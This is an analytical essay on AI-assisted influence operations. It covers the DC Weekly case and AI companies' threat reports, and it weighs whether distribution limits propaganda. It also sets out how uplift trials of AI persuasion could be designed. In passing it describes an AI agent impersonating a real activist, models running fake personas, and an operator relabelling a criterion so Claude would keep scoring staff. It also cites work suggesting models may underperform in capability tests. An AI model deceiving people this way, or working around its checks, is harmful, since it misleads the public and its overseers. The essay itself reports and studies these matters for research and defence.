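Here *pᵢ* is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. An article on a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69 (with natural logarithms). The average rose from 0.29 before AI to 0.45 after, and it also rose with every other number of topics the researchers tried. But the average measures how much a typical article mixes topics, not how varied the site was. A site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score 0.

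The change in the operation's sources is better evidence that its range widened. Before AI, the operators needed sources that already had the slant they wanted. Afterwards, they could take a story from a mainstream outlet and have the model add the slant. Some articles still contained the model's notes to its users, including one saying that the text favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively. The mix of subjects also changed. A classifier scored articles from 0 to 1 on whether they mentioned guns, and the average rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. Scores for crime also rose, while scores for US domestic news fell. Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for coverage of Israel and Ukraine.

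The model also seems to have helped choose the stories. It scored source articles in some of its leftover notes, such as giving 75 to a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency, and explained why each story was important. The operators presumably published the articles with the highest scores, although the researchers don't know whether a person checked them. The scores rated a story's importance rather than its power to persuade.

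For the survey experiment, the researchers randomly picked ten articles about the invasion of Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 Americans. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI ones, but the difference could have been chance. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 1.2 points on a 100-point scale (*p* = 0.513, which implies a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way).

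AI let the operators publish more than twice as much without a detectable loss in persuasiveness. But writing had taken them almost no effort before, since they were copying the text. Instead, AI probably relieved a shortage of stories with the right slant, and it made the copying harder to spot.

The study measured only one of the three factors in a campaign's total effect, the effect per person. It has no data on how many people visited the site or read the articles. The articles were a backdrop that made the site look like a real news outlet, so that it could publish more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The survey did not test how much the AI-written backdrop contributed to that spread, and a reader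 who saw the yacht story in a politician's post may never have seen the rest of the site.

### The argument that distribution was always the limit

In *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argue that AI gives propagandists "a cost reduction, not new capabilities", and that the bottleneck has always been distributing disinformation. They therefore think that watermarks and AI-text detectors address the wrong problem, and that society should strengthen existing defences such as fact-checking.

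Simon and Altay reach a similar conclusion in *Generative AI and elections*, an article for the Reuters Institute at Oxford. They argue that for fears about AI misinformation to come true, AI would have to help producers of misinformation more than honest publishers, and the misinformation would have to reach people, hold their attention, and persuade them. They identify attention as the main bottleneck because people have a fixed amount of it, and a political post competes with entertainment as well as with other political content.

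They also argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. The people who consume most of it go looking for it, and they could already find plenty. The source matters too. A shaky phone video shared by the BBC will have far more influence than a polished one from an ordinary user. AI can improve the video, but it can do little to make the person posting it more trustworthy. The DC Weekly survey supports this, because readers trusted the site no more after it adopted AI.

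Simon and Altay allow one possible exception. AI content could have a stronger effect where little information circulates on a subject or in a place, although they see no reason why it would do better than authentic content.

A reader who commented on Kapoor and Narayanan's post objected that AI does more than cut costs, because it can tailor messages to each person and hold a conversation. Later experiments found that conversation can be very persuasive but that personalization adds little. The persuader still has to get people to talk, though, so reach remains a problem.

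Early cases fitted the distribution argument well. In May 2024, OpenAI first reported on covert operations that had used its models, having found five. Ben Nimmo, one of its investigators, told LAist that AI had helped them produce more and translate better but had not solved their main challenge, which was distribution. OpenAI rated them on the Breakout Scale, which uses six categories to measure how far an operation's content spreads. Category One content stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean that it spread to more platforms, media and real audiences. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, none of the five rated above Category Two.

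### Where later operations found an audience

By 2026 the AI companies had a wider range of cases. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes nine influence operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. The operations that reached the most real people did so through state media, including FM radio, shortwave and global television. The table compares three of these cases with three from OpenAI.

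| Operation | What AI produced | How the content reached people | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political campaign | Social media posts in batches of 50 | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 |
| French advertising agency | Many of at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | About 70 fake news sites and more than 300 accounts on X | 2 |
| Russian-run "International Burke Institute" | Promotional posts | A fake think tank's website, social media and Telegram channels | Low 3 |
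| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | 4 |
| Chinese-origin "Sponsored Discontent" | Posts and long articles | Latin American news outlets, possibly for payment | 4 |
| Russian-run "Dark Clark" | Mostly internal reports, plus fake leaked documents | A front research centre, impersonated officials and real news outlets | 5 |

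The French agency's operation is the best test of whether publishing more content brings more readers. The agency had Claude write original stories and rewrite real ones with whatever political slant the customer seemed to want, and it ran far more sites than the Russian operation behind DC Weekly. Most of its articles got almost no visible response, but Anthropic stopped it early, so nobody knows whether it would have built an audience with another year.

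OpenAI found that the operators behind Sponsored Discontent got minimal engagement on social media posts attacking a Chinese dissident, while their long articles criticising the United States appeared in established Latin American outlets. OpenAI couldn't measure how many people read those articles.

This evidence fits the distribution argument less neatly than the categories suggest, because the scale depends partly on the kind of channel. An operation that gets onto the radio moves up a category however few people are listening. OpenAI (2025) originally put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category Three, largely because of its apparent partnerships with other organisations. By August 2025, the operation's main X account for an outlet called "Newstop Africa" had 172 followers. Its YouTube channel, which had an AI newsreader, had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found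 no sign that anyone had shared the videos elsewhere. The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

### Front organisations in October 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts behind Dark Clark and an Iranian operation it named Bogus Bylines, and described both in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had rated Category Five, but AI wrote little of its propaganda. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior.

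The operators worked from Russia and mostly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, although some of their activity concerned politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes how they used an invented person to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They recruited local people who, as far as OpenAI can tell, did the research in good faith without knowing they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was their own work.

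ChatGPT wrote some of the deceptive material, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers and officials had to deny them. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) adds that the operators impersonated officials, tricked schools into holding events for use as anti-Ukrainian propaganda, and planted false stories in real news outlets.

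Some of this evidence comes from the operators' own accounts. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026), an NPR story, reports that they used ChatGPT to update their bosses, and people have a reason to exaggerate in such updates. Covert operators also have little data on whether they changed anyone's opinion, so press coverage is an easy success to report. The official denials are better evidence because the operators didn't write them.

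The Iranian operation allows a comparison of two tactics used by the same operators. They used seven fake journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, and one outlet had almost two million followers on Facebook. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

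ChatGPT helped polish the articles and draft the pitches to editors. The articles and comments had different outcomes because editors chose to publish the articles, which gave them an audience the comments lacked. Follower counts don't measure readership, but even a few readers per thousand followers would be several thousand people. The rate of about six articles a month also suggests that writing did not hold the operators back, since seven freelancers could manage that without AI.

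### The human skills in these operations

The successful parts of Dark Clark all relied on social judgment, mostly directed at people other than voters. Its operators had to invent a research centre whose subject would not make anyone think of Ukraine. They had to hire people, give them believable work and keep their trust, and they had to know whose name on an email would lead a school to hold an event. The Iranian operators similarly had to find editors who would accept work from an unknown freelancer. Aesthetic judgment seems to have mattered much less, beyond making a document look official.

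OpenAI said the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", as one would expect if the hard part was dealing with institutions. But skill is hard to separate from money in these cases. The evidence links Dark Clark to a successor of Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence network, which would have had staff, contacts and a payroll. The Sponsored Discontent operators may have paid for their place in newspapers. An amateur with excellent judgment but no budget might not have been able to do either.

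A front organisation doesn't guarantee an audience either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel that published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that was flattering to Russia. Its website listed famous scholars as experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles the institute attributed to experts and found copies of 34 elsewhere online. One article, about migration, was credited to a professor of food science. The institute's promotional posts, which ChatGPT wrote, typically got few views, and its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

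Its operators made careless mistakes that a knowledgeable person would have caught. An article about Germany referred to the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light where any German would have known the correct phrase. UNICEF denied being a partner of the institute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. Dark Clark, by contrast, had local employees doing original work. This may explain its wider spread, but two operations with different aims, regions and methods are too few to be sure.

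Organisational work can also be automated. Anthropic found operators using Claude to write doctrine manuals, plans for officials and databases of targets, work that would otherwise need a large staff. In the Central African operation, the Russian organiser scored employees' articles against political criteria and asked Claude to recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the organiser gave the weighting a neutral label and kept the scoring. People still made the political choices, as in the Kenyan campaign, where they settled the message before asking for any posts.

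### AI that runs the accounts

Some operators have gone further and let a model make the social decisions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, each with a persona that had its own politics. When a real user posted something, Claude decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore it, and wrote any comment. Claude also made some of the aesthetic judgments, evaluating images that other AI tools had made for the accounts.

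The fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, though this could mean only that a fake account had liked a stranger's post. None of their content went viral, which isn't clearly a failure because the operator was aiming for steady, long-term engagement with moderate political views. Anthropic doesn't report how many people replied or whether any changed their views, and there was no comparison with accounts run by people. The case shows that an operator was willing to let a model make these decisions, but it doesn't show that the model made them well.

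In the most intimate case, described in Anthropic's 2026 report, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement had an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, impersonate a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style and then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know. The operators didn't have to build trust, because his contacts already trusted him. The agent's role was to keep up the impersonation across many conversations. People still ran the wider operation, and a committee approved its output. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

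Documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, suggest that it uses AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). A Lawfare podcast describes GoLaxy's "Smart Propaganda System", which gathers millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. The documents are good evidence of the company's ambitions, but they don't establish that the system persuaded anyone.

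Researchers at the University of Southern California tested coordination among AI agents in a simulated social network. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, dozens of agents told only to support a candidate began to amplify one another's messages without a script. If that carries over to real platforms, an operator would no longer need to plan who posts what and when. But the agents' audience was simulated, so the experiment is stronger evidence that agents could save an operator time than that they could win real people's attention.

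### Could agents solve the reach problem?

The best reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that distribution also takes labour, such as building a following, befriending influencers and pitching to editors, and agents could do this work cheaply. CSIS's *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary on agents in information operations, credits the Roman emperor Augustus with pioneering the timing and targeting of propaganda, as well as writing messages that resonated. If agents can also handle timing and targeting, cheap content generation would make it cheap to reach an audience too.

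How well this works depends mostly on how many strangers answer. Suppose the five people with the trade treaty run 100 AI accounts that each approach 500 voters, roughly the scale of the service Anthropic found in 2025. If 1% of those voters have a real conversation, about the response rate of the Wisconsin texting campaign, and each conversation has a lasting effect of five percentage points, the group wins 25 new opponents of the treaty. It would need 1,600 accounts to match the 400 it would win by showing a post to 200,000 people.

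The operation Anthropic found targeting Malaysia had about a thousand fake accounts, and its content still didn't spread beyond its own network. However, a friendly persona in a shared online community might do much better than a text from a campaign. If 10% of people had a real conversation with such a persona, 160 accounts would be enough. The argument depends on that rate, which nobody seems to have measured for covert AI accounts.

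Agents could also try to win over people who already have an audience. Persuading one influencer could be more useful than thousands of conversations with voters. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese operators who invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer to keep criticising the United States. They also had ChatGPT write code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Their other main subject was opposition to American data centres, and OpenAI found no meaningful spread of that content beyond the operators' own activity.

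If many operators used cheap AI agents to pitch articles and court influencers, gatekeepers would probably react. Seven fake journalists can place a hundred articles, but seven thousand would be pitching to the same editors, who would soon start checking freelancers' identities. Influencers could stop trusting admiring strangers. The agents might help early operators a good deal but later ones much less, because the supply of human attention would not have grown.

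Automated operations also make mistakes on a large scale. The French agency's websites published nearly identical articles about a conflict in central Africa within three minutes of each other, which helped investigators connect them. A person running ten accounts by hand is slower but leaves less of a pattern. Using a commercial model also lets its developer observe the operation. OpenAI began by looking at AI-written posts and uncovered the entire Burke Institute.

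Renée DiResta once argued that writing was the bottleneck for propagandists. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta now argues that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but whether those campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question.

### Exposed operations are a biased sample

The operations described here were all exposed, and undetected ones may be quite different. It isn't obvious whether this makes the success rate look too low or too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 operations reach a large audience. If skilled operators are better at hiding, investigators might expose 60% of the failures and only 20% of the successes. The public would then hear of 54 failures and 2 successes, a success rate of about 4%. But large audiences also attract journalists, so successes might be exposed more often. If 80% of the successes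 and 30% of the failures were exposed, the success rate would appear to be about 23%.

The AI companies' cases have further biases. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical, so they probably make AI's role look more inventive than it usually is. Anthropic also can't see what an operation does with content once it leaves Claude. It stopped some operations before they had published much, so their small audiences partly reflect when it intervened. An AI company may also prefer to describe its product as a minor part of a campaign that people would have run anyway.

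Operators also use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people behind Anthropic's influence-for-hire case were the same ones OpenAI had disrupted the year before under the name "A2Z". Each company had seen part of their work. Dark Clark's operators, who OpenAI reports mostly used ChatGPT for internal reports, may therefore have written their propaganda by hand or with another company's model.

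Operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no record with any AI company. Outsiders can still find them through what they publish, as they did with DC Weekly. But the researchers could tell which model DC Weekly used only because its operators forgot to delete the notice at the end of an article.

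## How to measure what AI adds to a propagandist

Exposed operations can't show how much AI helped, because nobody saw the same operators do the same job without it. DC Weekly came closest to allowing that comparison, but its operators may have changed their staff or budget when they switched to AI. An experiment can make the comparison by having people do the same job with and without AI.

### What an uplift study compares

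Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they had before. To measure it, researchers give volunteers a task, let a random half of them use AI, and score the results. The idea is most familiar from work on weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, sets a threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. In a propaganda study, volunteers would all write a message for the same brief, and researchers would score each message by how much it persuaded readers who didn't know whether its writer had used AI.

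Most persuasion experiments compare AI working alone with a person working alone, which doesn't measure how much AI adds to what a person can do. In a made-up example, a person's message moves opinion by 3 points and an AI system's by 4. A person using AI might then move opinion by 3.5 points if they make the AI's message worse, by 4 if they add nothing, or by 5 if they improve it. The uplift over the person working alone would be 0.5, 1 or 2 points, but the experiment would measure a 1-point difference in every case.

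Whether human judgment is the bottleneck depends on how people using AI compare with AI alone. A study therefore needs to test people without AI, people with AI, and AI by itself. The contest between AI and expert persuaders had no group of people using AI, since even the coached debaters wrote their own replies.

Researchers also have to decide what the control group may use. If they ban AI, they measure everything AI contributes. If they allow last year's model and give the other group a new one, they measure what the new model adds, which is more useful to a company deciding whether to release it.

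### The closest existing experiments

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned AI help to novices or campaign staff and then measured how persuasive their work was. In the 2024 abortion ad test by Higher Ground Labs, agencies used AI to different degrees, but differences in the teams' skill may have been mistaken for effects of AI.

Röttger and colleagues came closer by comparing an unaided and an AI-assisted paragraph from the same person, which removes differences in skill between writers. But their 1.4-point gain isn't a clean estimate of uplift. The writers were explaining their own opinions and hadn't been asked to persuade anyone. The researchers also chose the 200 pairs in which AI had changed readers' impressions most and the 200 in which it had changed them least, so the average doesn't describe a typical writer.

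They also left out pairs in which the writer preferred the unaided paragraph, about 16% of the pairs in the main study. This was sensible for their purpose, since people rarely publish text they dislike. But testing writers' judgment requires those pairs, because they would have shown whether writers were right to reject the AI version.

The writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and a typical edited paragraph was 96% similar to the original. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. In a follow-up, warnings that AI tends to make opinions look more extreme changed neither the editing rate nor the preference. An uplift study with volunteers like these would come close to measuring the AI alone, so researchers should record how much each volunteer edits the AI's text.

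### Crossing drafting with selection

The most direct test of the claim that human judgment is the bottleneck would vary who writes the drafts and, separately, who chooses among them. For each brief, human writers and an AI system would each write five drafts. From each set of five, researchers would pick one draft at random, have a novice pick one, have a campaign professional pick one, and use a message test to pick one. New readers would read the chosen drafts, while a control group read something unrelated.

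Bai and colleagues ran part of this design by having lay people pick from five AI messages, but nobody picked among the human messages, and no professionals took part.

Here are invented results, in points of opinion change, that would support the judgment claim:

| Who wrote the drafts | Random choice | Novice's choice | Professional's choice | Message test's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
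| AI | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

In this example, AI drafts are no better than human ones when chance picks them, but a professional gets much more out of them. The professional adds 0.3 points to human drafts and 1.3 points to AI drafts. The difference between those gains is the interaction:

interaction = (professional's choice − random choice, for AI drafts) − (professional's choice − random choice, for human drafts)

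The interaction, which is 1.0 here, is the extra value of good judgment when AI writes the drafts. If it is zero, a professional adds the same amount whoever wrote the drafts. If it is negative, judgment matters less with AI, perhaps because the AI drafts are all competent and similar.

Other patterns would support other positions:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| AI drafts beat human drafts by a similar margin however they are chosen, and choosing adds little | Generation is the bottleneck |
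| AI drafts beat human drafts only when a professional chooses | Human judgment is the bottleneck |
| The message test beats random choice, but professionals don't | Selection matters, but campaigns should pay for tests, not judges |
| Every combination moves opinion by about the same small amount | People are hard to persuade, whatever the message |

Whether something is a bottleneck also depends on cost, so researchers would have to compare each gain with what it costs. A professional who adds half a point for $500 is more cost-effective than one who adds the same for $50,000.

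Giving both sides five drafts is fair to the writers but removes AI's main advantage, which is volume. A second version could fix the budget instead, so that professionals choose from five human drafts or a hundred AI drafts. This version is also the most favourable to the judgment claim. In the middle case used for political advertisements, the interaction would equal the gain from having the extra drafts to choose from, which is 0.47 points for a strong judge and 0.07 points for a judge as weak as the political practitioners.

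The design can use fewer readers because all the judges choose from the same drafts. Researchers can measure each draft's effect once, then average the effects of the drafts that each judge picked. But the message test needs separate readers. If researchers used the same answers to pick the winning draft and to measure its effect, a draft that won partly by luck would look more effective than it is.

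### How many readers the test needs

The formula used earlier for comparing AI and human ads also gives the number of readers. With its factor of 16 written out, each group in a simple comparison needs at least

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

Here *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect. As for message tests, *s* is the standard deviation of readers' answers after allowing for what the researchers already know about those readers. The 1.96 comes from a 5% test, which reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size *d*.

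With an *s* of 15 points on a 100-point scale, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 3,500 readers per group. Halving the difference quadruples the readers needed, so detecting half a point takes about 14,000 per group. An *s* of 15 assumes researchers ask each person's opinion both before and after the message. If they know only things like party and age, *s* is closer to 25, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 9,800 readers per group.

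Many published studies were designed to detect larger differences. Gallegos and colleagues designed their experiment on AI labels to detect a 3-point gap, which they calculated would take 500 people per label. That sample was far too small to tell whether the 1-point gap they found was real.

Measuring the interaction takes even more readers. The estimate combines four groups, and chance variation in each adds to its uncertainty, so every group must be twice as large as in a simple comparison. Detecting an interaction of half a point takes about 28,000 readings per group, or 113,000 in all. One person can read messages on several issues, as participants did in the study by Röttger and colleagues, so at four messages each the experiment would need about 28,000 people.

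That is roughly enough to detect the benefit of a strong judge choosing from a hundred AI drafts. Researchers would need well over a million readings per group to detect the 0.07-point benefit of a weak judge. A realistic trial therefore couldn't prove that professionals add nothing, but it could show that they add much less than half a point. Judgment would then be unlikely to be the bottleneck unless it cost almost nothing.

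### Why the test also needs many writers and messages

A study with many readers can still be imprecise if it tests few messages, because the messages are a sample too. Suppose each group reads five messages by a different writer, and the standard deviation of message effects is 1.5 points. The average effect of five messages has a standard error, or typical distance from the writer's true average, of 1.5 ÷ √5, or 0.67 points. The difference between the two groups has a standard error of 0.67 × √2, or about 0.95 points. A difference of that size could come from which messages were sampled, and recruiting more readers would not reduce this error.

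With *m* messages and *n* readers in each group, and a spread of σ, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × (σ² ÷ *m* + *s*² ÷ *n*))

A study with 3,500 readers per group should have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but with only five messages per group, the chance falls to about 17%. Researchers who analyse the results as if those five messages were the only ones that mattered, and then draw a conclusion about AI in general, will wrongly report a significant difference about half the time when AI and people write equally well on average.

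Using 100 messages per group, with about 5,500 readers, would restore 80% statistical power. Having both groups write for the same briefs would also help, because a brief that is easy to argue would then benefit both.

The number of writers also matters, because messages by one person tend to resemble each other. Suppose half the variance in message effects comes from differences between writers. A hundred messages from ten writers then give no more precision than 18 messages from 18 writers. The study that compared GPT-4 with political consultants had only eight consultants, so a few weak ones could have produced much of GPT-4's lead. One AI model with one prompt is like a single writer, so a study needs several models and several people writing prompts to draw conclusions about AI in general. It also needs enough judges, because five professionals with unusually good or bad instincts could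 decide the result.

### What a survey trial would miss

Even a very large trial would measure persuasion among people paid to read the messages, which may understate the value of human judgment. In a survey, a dull but informative message gets as much attention as a striking one, but on a phone most people would scroll past the dull one. Much of the value of aesthetic judgment may lie in getting messages noticed. Researchers could put the messages in an imitation social media feed and record which ones people stop to read, though people who know they are in a study may still read more than usual.

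Another weakness is that studies measure outcomes a few minutes after people read the text. If 40% of a 1-point difference remains after a month, detecting that 0.4-point difference takes about 22,000 readers per group, all of whom have to return for the follow-up.

Studies often use lay volunteers instead of professionals, mostly because volunteers are cheaper. This probably exaggerates uplift for experienced operators, since AI seems to help weak writers most. Lay volunteers are a reasonable stand-in for amateurs like the five people with the trade treaty. Experts will take part if the terms are good enough. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* paid professional canvassers £140 an hour and gave elite debaters three weeks' notice. An uplift trial could recruit campaign staff in the same way.

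Results may not carry over between countries. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Their study also shows how much the results depend on the control group. Some participants chatted with a model that argued for one side, and the others read cards arguing for the same side. On public policy, the model changed beliefs more than the cards did. On health, where the cards carried what looked like reviews from focus groups, the model did much less well. When the researchers gave it a goal but did not tell it to manipulate anyone, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a participant's existing belief. A study that compared AI with weak human messages would make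 AI look better than it is.

The AI system may also do worse in a test than it would for a real propagandist. For example, it might refuse to write hateful or false material. Chen, Kalla and Le's chatbots agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation, but the subjects were ordinary policies such as the minimum wage. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) adds that tests of dangerous capabilities assume the model is doing its best, which may not be true. OpenAI's rule for the capabilities it tracks is to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, and a persuasion trial could do the same.

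New models also come out faster than studies can be published. Bai and colleagues ran their experiments in late 2022 and published them in July 2025. Chen, Kalla and Le had to run a second experiment three months after their first because newer models had come out. Researchers could reuse the briefs, human drafts and survey, and replace only the AI drafts whenever a new model appears. Each round would still need new readers for some of the human drafts, or a change in the public mood could be mistaken for an improvement in AI.

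Reaching people is the hardest stage for covert operations and the hardest to include in a trial. Researchers can imitate a feed, but they could learn how well AI helps a fake persona win over a real community only by running one there.

### Testing propaganda on real people

Measuring how well propaganda persuades may require changing participants' minds for the worse. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in such a study would be indefensible, so they used milder substitutes. Participants chose between invented food supplements, divided imaginary money between invented investment funds, and decided whether to sign petitions and donate to invented non-profits. A Google DeepMind ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. At the end, all participants received a video and written explanation of the deception, then took a compulsory quiz to check that they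 had understood it.

These precautions make the results less realistic. People are unlikely to have strong feelings about a fictional supplement, while political propaganda often concerns religion, ethnicity or war. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically on deeply held beliefs, where people may be more vulnerable. King also warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

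Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit. This gave them more realistic evidence than a survey could provide, but the people they studied had no chance to refuse to take part.

A survey trial can also limit its overall effect on opinion. If 28,000 readers all saw messages for one side, the messages moved them by 3 points, and 40% of that shift lasted, about 340 people would end up with a changed view. If half the messages argued for each side, the changes would roughly cancel out. Röttger and colleagues chose propositions balanced between left and right. Individual readers' opinions would still change, though, and a debriefing can probably correct a false claim more easily than it can reverse a changed opinion.

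An uplift trial is also risky because its volunteers practise making propaganda and its results rank messages by how well they work. To reduce the risk, researchers could test only ordinary policy disputes and publish the average effects without the most persuasive messages. Google DeepMind released everything needed to repeat its manipulation studies, which helps other researchers check them. Releasing materials is easier to defend for a test of invented supplements than for a collection of the most persuasive lies about an election.

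### What AI developers and governments test

OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety framework in April 2025, by which time recent models had reached a "medium" level of persuasion risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The new version covers only capabilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to undo, and OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria.

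According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company relies on rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using them for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse to address persuasion risks. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue rather than a core risk, as it once did.

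OpenAI addressed persuasion again in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law. The framework lists harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk. It has three levels of risk for cyberattacks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring models after release may protect better than testing them beforehand.

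Monitoring can catch an actual operation, while a test of how well a model writes won't reveal much about the danger if a campaign's success depends mostly on how it reaches people. But monitoring doesn't show how much worse the operators would have done without the model, and it can't cover models that people run on their own computers. Difficulty is a weak reason not to test, since a trial of the kind described here would need fewer than 30,000 readers.

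Google does have a threshold, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in September 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps it, still marked as exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. For such models, Google recommends only moderately strict security against theft, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

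The definition covers changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model", so it fits a chatbot that manipulates its users but not a propagandist who has a model write a thousand posts for other people to read. Google's human studies have the same limit, and Akbulut and colleagues say they didn't assess AI as a tool for producing influence campaigns.

One of their results is still relevant to what a propagandist's instructions can add. When the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies on public policy contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% when they only gave it a goal. But Gemini did not change more minds when told to use these tactics. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to be less successful, although that is only a correlation.

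The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has done the most experimental work. The risks it studies include the use of AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive people. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes research by the institute's team with nearly 100,000 participants. The institute's researchers helped run the *Levers* study, the contest with expert persuaders and the writing experiments by Röttger and colleagues. Because the most persuasive techniques in the *Levers* study also made models less accurate, the institute stresses the need for robust evaluation standards.

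Adding one more group could turn the contest with experts into an uplift study. The researchers already had professional canvassers, elite debaters, AI systems and thousands of people to persuade. In the new group, some of the canvassers and debaters would see the AI's suggested reply and could send, edit or replace it. The results would show whether skilled people make a persuasive AI system better or only slow it down.
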